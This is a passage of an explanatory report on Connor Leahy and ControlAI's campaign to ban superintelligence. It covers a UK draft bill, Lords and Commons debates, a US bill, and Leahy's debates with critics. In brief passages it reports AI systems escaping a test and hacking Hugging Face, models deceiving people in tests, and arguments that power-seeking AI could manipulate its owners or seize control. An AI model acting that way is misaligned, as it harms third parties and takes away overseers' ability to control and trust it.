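Nobody questioned Leahy about his evidence, though some of it needed questioning. He said it was rare to find an expert who thought superintelligence was more than ten years away. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates, shows that ten weeks earlier a Conservative peer, Lord Ranger, told the House of Lords that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Neither man cited a survey. Leahy also said his British colleagues had built a coalition of over 100 "members of Parliament", which normally means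 members of the elected House of Commons. ControlAI's own count is of "UK lawmakers" and includes unelected peers.

Leahy told the senators, "It should be illegal to attempt to build superintelligence," and said only the police and the military had the power to enforce such a ban. On Democracy Now! he compared the ban to the law against building a nuclear bomb.

### How a ban would work

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the UK Parliament, would write this demand into law. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, evade or displace the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally developed one, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide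 turnover, whichever was greater, and would normally have to order the model destroyed.

It would be hard to prove that a system met this definition before it existed, and by then, on Leahy's argument, it would be too late. The draft therefore also restricts what a developer would need along the way:

- **Computing power.** The Home Secretary would designate major suppliers of AI computing. They would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as they knew, for what purpose.
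- **Dangerous skills.** The draft names hacking, manipulating people into causing harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding models for getting better at these.
- **Automated AI research.** Intentionally working towards AI that does much of AI research by itself would be a crime, with the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

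Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's AI systems without letting the company watch. If a system's dangerous capabilities were approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop work for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no law. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year about it.

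The draft has no procedure for lifting the ban if scientists learn how to control a superintelligence, which Leahy thinks is eventually possible. Speaking to the Canadian senators, he praised nuclear regulators for licensing a reactor only after its designers have shown in detail why it is safe. A similar licensing process would fit his comparison better than an open-ended ban, although Parliament could always repeal the law.

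### Definition, detection and rivals

In January 2026 a British minister told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief. ControlAI's definition avoids much of that disagreement because it does not require measuring intelligence. It would also exclude systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which is superhuman at one narrow task but cannot overpower a police force.

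The rules on dangerous skills are harder to defend as a narrow ban. A court would presume a substantial risk of creating superintelligence whenever a developer's work materially improved one of the listed skills, though prosecutors would still have to show that the developer acted recklessly. Alfour told the Canadian MPs that existing systems were already good at hacking and persuasion. A company that makes an ordinary general-purpose model better at programming could easily make it better at hacking too. ControlAI may well want to stop that, but the proposal would then affect ordinary AI models as well as superintelligence, which does not yet exist.

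When the Lords debated an international moratorium on 29 January, Lord Markham, a Conservative, was mainly worried about detection. In the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2026), he pointed out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can see, and that North Korea had built them anyway. He thought superintelligence would be far easier to hide. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, called a moratorium "unenforceable" after talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

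ControlAI's answer is to monitor computing power. In an earlier debate, another Conservative peer had noted that the most advanced systems depend on chips made with scarce machines and installed in massive data centres. That makes Markham's fear of al-Qaeda secretly building a superintelligence far-fetched for now, though less so if the necessary computing gets cheaper. Because the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one, inspectors would have to check how people were using them as well as count them, in China and the United States as well as in Britain. Leahy calls for a "trust-but-verify regime" but did not tell the senators what inspectors would look for.

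A Canadian MP asked whether Canada would fall behind by stopping first. Alfour and Leahy replied that nobody wins by building something nobody can control, which Leahy also says about racing China. Leahy went further with the senators, proposing sanctions against countries that did not comply and, if necessary, "defensive measures" like those that states take against weapons of mass destruction.

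Leahy did not explain what those measures would be. They might mean sabotage or an air strike on a foreign data centre, and the countries most likely to build a superintelligence have nuclear weapons. A ban that depended on attacking them could start the kind of war it was supposed to make unnecessary. Leahy needed to compare the danger of such a war with the danger of superintelligence, but he did not do so in either hearing.

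Leahy prefers a more peaceful precedent, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. He reminded the Canadian MPs that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed it during the Cold War. The treaty shows that rivals can agree on a common danger, but it took more than 20 years for every country to ratify it, and Leahy expects superintelligence within five years. Manufacturers could also switch to other chemicals. Leahy would presumably offer AI companies narrower systems as a substitute, but some of them say their purpose is to build superintelligence.

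Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who worked for years on nuclear disarmament, also thinks no one can win the race. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argued that all governments should therefore be able to agree on a ban. President Trump, who believes the race can be won, said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

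### ControlAI's campaign at Westminster

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, leads its British campaign. ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians systematically in November 2024 and says it has briefed more than 150, as well as the Prime Minister's office. Leahy told the Canadian senators that his "colleagues" had done the British work, and nothing suggests he organised it.

The campaign was most visible in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, when Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate by thanking ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He then made three requests much like those Leahy had put to the Canadian MPs five weeks earlier: recognise the extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and champion an international ban. Another peer in the debate credited ControlAI's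 briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight, according to Westminster Brief.

The resemblance is good evidence that ControlAI influenced what Fairfax asked for, but much weaker evidence that it made him care about the issue. He was already warning the Lords about extinction in July 2023, more than a year before the briefings began. In Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), he credited a young AI researcher at Cambridge with helping him. Other campaigners were active too. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two members of PauseAI, a separate group (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

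The debate on 29 January was about the moratorium itself. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, thanked ControlAI and asked what plans the government had to propose a moratorium internationally. He said Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had offered to support a pause if every other company and country joined. The Bishop of Hereford thought a moratorium was the only safe course until machines could combine intelligence with wisdom and love. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under Trump and might well obstruct countries that tried. Markham objected to a moratorium that would bind only the West, although Hunt had asked for an international one.

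Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, did not take up the idea. She said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and was helping to distribute £15 million for alignment research. She argued that Britain should aim to lead in developing and using AI, saying, "This is the way that will keep us safest of all." *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) treated this as a dismissal of Hunt's call. Lloyd's strategy might give Britain more influence over how others build AI, but it would offer little protection if an American or Chinese company built something uncontrollable.

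*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers were backing the campaign by the end of July, fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had joined them, explained in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that they recognised superintelligence as a security threat and supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The figure does not measure support for a ban, since a lawmaker could agree with both positions and still think a ban unworkable.

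Sobel wanted the ban, and on 8 September he introduced ControlAI's bill in the Commons. The government refused to support it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures on national security. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. By then events were also helping the campaigners. Sobel's article began with the July incident in which OpenAI's systems escaped a test and hacked another company, which would have worried some MPs even without a briefing from ControlAI.

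### Washington, and the Sanders and Casar bill

Leahy has a more direct role in the United States. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, in work that he leads. It does not say how many were elected members. Leahy was only an adviser until March 2026, so some of the briefings probably took place before he was in charge. ControlAI also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages asking their representatives to support a ban. The number of people may be much lower, since one person can write to two senators and a member of the House.

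Leahy told the Canadian senators that the main obstacle in Washington was ignorance, because most lawmakers in both parties had never heard of the problem. He may be right, but a politician who looks concerned in a private meeting has not yet had to vote against an industry or a president. Leahy also told the senators that he opposed slowing the construction of data centres, because he thought the companies would take their work to China or elsewhere.

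The proposal in Congress closest to his came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026. Their bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) reported a maximum sentence of 20 years, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require the government to pursue international agreements on a ban.

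Like ControlAI's draft, the bill would prohibit some of the abilities that might lead to superintelligence, including deceiving humans and helping to design biological weapons. Models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict reading of the bill could cover existing systems. Casar said it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

ControlAI had said it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but there is no public evidence that Leahy or his colleagues wrote this one. Roll Call's report did not mention them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an American campaign group, shares their concern and praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". The bill has not become law, and Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme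 to control" AI.

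## How commentators and opponents responded

Leahy's fellow guests on CNN had only a few minutes each to disagree with him. Two opponents who wanted faster AI development later debated him at length. Some of his harshest critics share his fear of extinction.

### Two long debates

George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, debated Leahy for 90 minutes on Tim Scarfe's podcast in 2023. He agreed at the start that AI would overtake people and that intelligence was very dangerous, but he feared a small group having a superintelligence when he did not. He compared such a group to a farmer who rules thousands of chickens because he is cleverer than they are, and said that letting only trusted organisations use powerful AI would put everyone else in the chickens' position. He wanted developers to publish their systems so that people could have an AI at home to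 protect them from everyone else's.

Leahy shared the worry about misuse, but he didn't expect anyone to have a superintelligence on their side. He said that unless someone solved alignment, the world would have several superintelligences that fought or cooperated with each other and ignored humans.

Hotz doubted that AI would seek power by default, because he thought people's desire for power came from evolution. Leahy answered that nobody tells a chess program to collect queens, but it will give up a pawn for one because a queen can do more. Hotz accepted this and moved to a better argument, that a system seeking power will fail if equally capable systems oppose it. He said an AI a hundred times smarter than anything else could seize all of Microsoft's cloud computers, but not if Microsoft had a similar AI guarding them.

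The main question in Leahy's debate with Hotz was whether an AI guard would be loyal to its owner. Leahy asked why an AI that wanted power would not manipulate its owner. Hotz admitted that he could not stop an AI that decided to betray him, and said he would "treat it as an equal, and hope for the best". He did not believe anyone could make an AI care about people, which made him more pessimistic about alignment than Leahy. Leahy said he would be happy to talk about going faster with AI if someone showed him how to do that.

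Hotz's balance of power might stop any one AI system from ruling the rest, but it helps humans only if some of the systems would protect them, and he thought the problem of making AI do that was insoluble. His fear of concentrated power is harder to answer. He said that keeping a doomsday technology out of everyone's hands would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny", and that he would rather die. Leahy was more optimistic and thought people could agree to such limits without tyranny, since they already cooperate far better than other animals. He had seen a video of a man screaming in a politician's face in parliament while nobody threw a punch, and he said that male chimpanzees from rival groups could not have managed it.

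In February 2024, Scarfe's podcast broadcast a three-hour debate between Leahy and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology and civilisation to grow as fast as possible. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), Verdon warned against excessive legislation and centralised control. The two first debated whether society should ban any technology at all, then discussed leaded petrol and publishing designs for the F-16 fighter jet.

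This debate was mainly about how far society should limit competition and who should enforce the limits. Leahy pointed out that states ultimately rely on force to uphold their laws. Verdon took this calmly at the time but later accused him on Twitter of calling for violence. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also worries about extinction, called the accusation "obvious highly overdetermined nonsense", because Leahy had only described how any country keeps the peace. He still thought raising the point was a tactical mistake.

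Mowshowitz also complained that Verdon kept switching between reasonable claims and much stronger ones. But he thought Verdon had asked Leahy some excellent questions, many of which lacked good answers. One still unanswered is how much force a ban would need, and Leahy's later talk of "defensive measures" against other countries has made it more pressing.

### Criticism from people who share his fears

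Mowshowitz published his review on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and some readers there were unhappy with Leahy's manner. One disliked his "culture war-esque public persona" and doubted that it would do any good. Another wanted only the calmest and most polished speakers to present the danger. That reader cited the scientist who loses her temper on television in the film *Don't Look Up*, and a third reader objected that a film is not evidence.

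A much more serious attack had appeared in June 2023 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members have funded much AI safety work. Two anonymous critics, writing as Omega, said that Conjecture's research was poor and that they had concerns about Leahy's character. They alleged that he told people what they wanted to hear, for example by talking to investors about products although the company's main interest was safety. They had also heard that Conjecture exaggerated its standing among safety researchers when it spoke to government. They feared that its outreach was alarmist and might make extinction risk seem less credible, although they were glad Leahy had made more people aware of the risk.

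The critics said their sources for the private conversations wanted confidentiality, so readers could not check those allegations. Other complaints rested on public events. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had grown partly out of EleutherAI, and the critics argued that this meant Leahy had helped speed up the AI race. He had also repeatedly changed his mind about publishing language models. He withheld his copy of GPT-2 for several months in 2019, argued in 2021 that releasing large models would help alignment research, and by 2022 was running a company with unusually strict secrecy rules.

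Conjecture, Leahy's company, called the post a "hit piece" and said it drew on confidential discussions with funders. The critics replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, and said it had already admitted this publicly. It thought the real disagreement was about strategy, because effective altruists had supported OpenAI and Anthropic, while Conjecture wanted people to push for a ban on developing superintelligence. Leahy took a job campaigning for such a ban nearly three years later.

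Not everyone in the field trusted the critics, and another forum user demanded that they disclose their own funding and affiliations. In a comment on *Omega's shortform*, a reader called Oli disagreed "quite strongly" with the critique but thought its evidence about character was the most important part. The private allegations remain unproven and would not refute Leahy's argument even if true. They matter most for claims that rest only on his word, such as his accounts of what lawmakers tell him in private.

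When *The Compendium* came out in 2024, LessWrong readers examined its argument. One checked its claim that training a modern AI could use as much electricity as 1,000 American households use in a year, and calculated that training a large Meta model had used as much as 3,800 households. The authors promised to check their figures.

Another reader disputed the principle that powerful entities control weaker ones. He said that armies could overthrow most governments but seldom do, even though nobody can edit a general's mind as developers can edit an AI. Others replied that a coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers, who may refuse, whereas millions of copies of one AI might share the same values and coordinate easily. That difference is real, but the first reader was right that power alone does not decide who is in charge. The more powerful side's goals also matter, so *The Compendium*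 needed its argument about alignment to show that a superintelligence would want the wrong things.

### The backlash of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger supported him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that some of the field's best-known researchers did too. One was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences. He saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

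Several writers then objected to extinction warnings in general. They were responding to the companies and their employees, not to Leahy, but much of what they wrote also applies to his argument.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. The companies warning about superintelligence say AI will work out the missing steps by improving itself. Newport replied that futurists have been saying this since the 1960s, and that the idea lets them discuss catastrophe without explaining how the technology would become that capable.

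Leahy's usual answer to this kind of doubt is that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Developers have repeatedly produced abilities that they could not have written by hand, so not knowing how to build an ability is weaker evidence of a limit than it would be in ordinary engineering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute shares Leahy's view of the danger. In *The Problem*, written on its behalf, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also point out that AI often passes quickly through the human level. In the board game Go, it went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one.

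Go is a favourable example, because a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear. But AI has also advanced quickly elsewhere. One of Newport's readers cited ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test on which the best models scored at most 2% early in 2026 and far higher by September. The best evidence for Newport's view is Epoch AI's finding that models were still poor at inventing new training methods. He says "many, many key technical innovations" are missing but does not list them. Leahy likewise would not name the few insights he thought AGI still needed.

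Newport agrees with Leahy about more than his title suggests. He blamed OpenAI's pursuit of superintelligence when its systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI had taken a common type of AI agent, removed its restrictions and released many copies to do well on a hacking test. Newport compared this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he too wants someone to intervene, because he thinks the companies are too committed to superintelligence to behave responsibly. He could support strict rules on their experiments, but life imprisonment for trying to build superintelligence would make little sense if, as he believes, it is a fairy tale.

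Other critics say that nothing could prove the warnings wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text for them to answer. They also have an interest in the dispute, because they work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Leahy and his co-authors had tried to fill that gap a year earlier with *The Compendium*, but the charge of unfalsifiability has some force against his vaguer forecasts, such as the one he gave *TIME*.

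The Last Invention put an older version of this objection to Leahy and Soares, that people have always predicted the end of the world. The reply was that some warnings are correct, such as those of scientists in the 1920s who said leaded petrol would poison children. When physicists building the atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, their colleagues did the calculation instead of dismissing them as prophets of doom. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the warning because people have made similar ones before. But the physicists could settle the matter with equations. Nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence, so when the speaker added that "currently the calculations look grim", he was giving his judgement.

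### Whose interests does the warning serve?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball asked why the public believed people like Coxon, and argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate. He wrote that technology companies had for years encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions were beyond ordinary understanding. If AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses, a warning about it also flatters them. The companies also say that progress is inevitable, and journalists assume that the people who build the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thought that arguing over the percentage conceded too much.

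Leahy would agree with some of this. He rejects the idea that progress is inevitable, and he dismisses the companies' risk ratings as marketing. But he and his colleagues also rely on the authority Ball distrusts when they quote AI executives' estimates, as they often do, to show how serious the danger is. A listener who thinks those estimates have little basis should give them little weight, whoever quotes them.

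Ball's history is less convincing. He notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was warning about superintelligence in 2014, before OpenAI existed. The Last Invention traced the idea back to the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who began in the 1980s to discuss how to overcome human limits. Their online forum included a future founder of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who first tried to hasten superintelligence and later became its best-known opponent. The industry and the warnings came from overlapping groups of people, so it is hard to say that one invented the other.

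The charge of self-interest was more plausible when Leahy ran Conjecture. The company raised about $10 million, sold a transcription program and hoped to develop a safer kind of AI, so frightening people about its rivals' systems could have helped it. But asking governments to outlaw the industry's main ambition is unlikely to attract technology investors, and Conjecture eventually closed for lack of money.

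Leahy now has no obvious reason to help AI companies, but he does have a reason to make the danger sound as certain as he can. ControlAI promotes him as someone who can give general audiences "easily palatable explanations" of AI, and its campaign against extinction depends on people believing in the threat. The headline of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* is "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", but the 2023 statement that many of those experts signed did not say the two risks were equally large.

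### Present harms and the public's attention

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) accepts that people should worry about a future superintelligence, but argues that the debate overlooks an existing danger, which is that people trust AI even though it is unreliable. It cites a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board it, and aircraft had already taken off when officials discovered the mistake. The article also blames military AI for civilian deaths in Iran and Gaza, and describes students who hand so much of their work to chatbots that they stop learning.

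Leahy has never claimed that only extinction matters. He warned Amanpour's viewers about voice-cloning scams, and in early 2024 he told *TIME* that governments should begin by regulating deepfakes. The story of the ship also resembles his account of how people will lose control, by handing decisions to machines because they are quick and convenient. But an ordinary chatbot made the mistake, so stopping superintelligence would not have prevented it. Only better rules for military use of such tools would have helped.

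Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, in which a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, though politicians with limited time might still neglect one danger for the other.

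The experiments did not involve Leahy, and nobody appears to have measured how his appearances affect what people believe. ControlAI's counts of supportive lawmakers and messages to Congress do not measure this effect either, because they leave out anyone who heard him and was unmoved or put off.

The basic argument very quickly persuaded some people, including Leahy. He told The Last Invention that he was an accelerationist from about 16 to 19 and hoped to cure all diseases by building intelligence. Then he read a blog post in which Yudkowsky argued that something much smarter than people would probably be hard to control. "I'm like, oh yeah, duh," he recalled, "and I just changed my mind." Andy Mills, who interviewed him for the programme, had spoken to many people with similar fears and thought Leahy and Soares summed up the case best.

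Others find the same argument absurd. A LessWrong reader who had tried the argument on his family said they expected an AGI to be much like a person, cooperative and ethical, and could not see why it would kill everyone. He suggested that *The Compendium* acknowledge early on how crazy the claim sounds. A co-author replied that this kind of hedging "makes you sound far more uncertain and defensive than you really want to".
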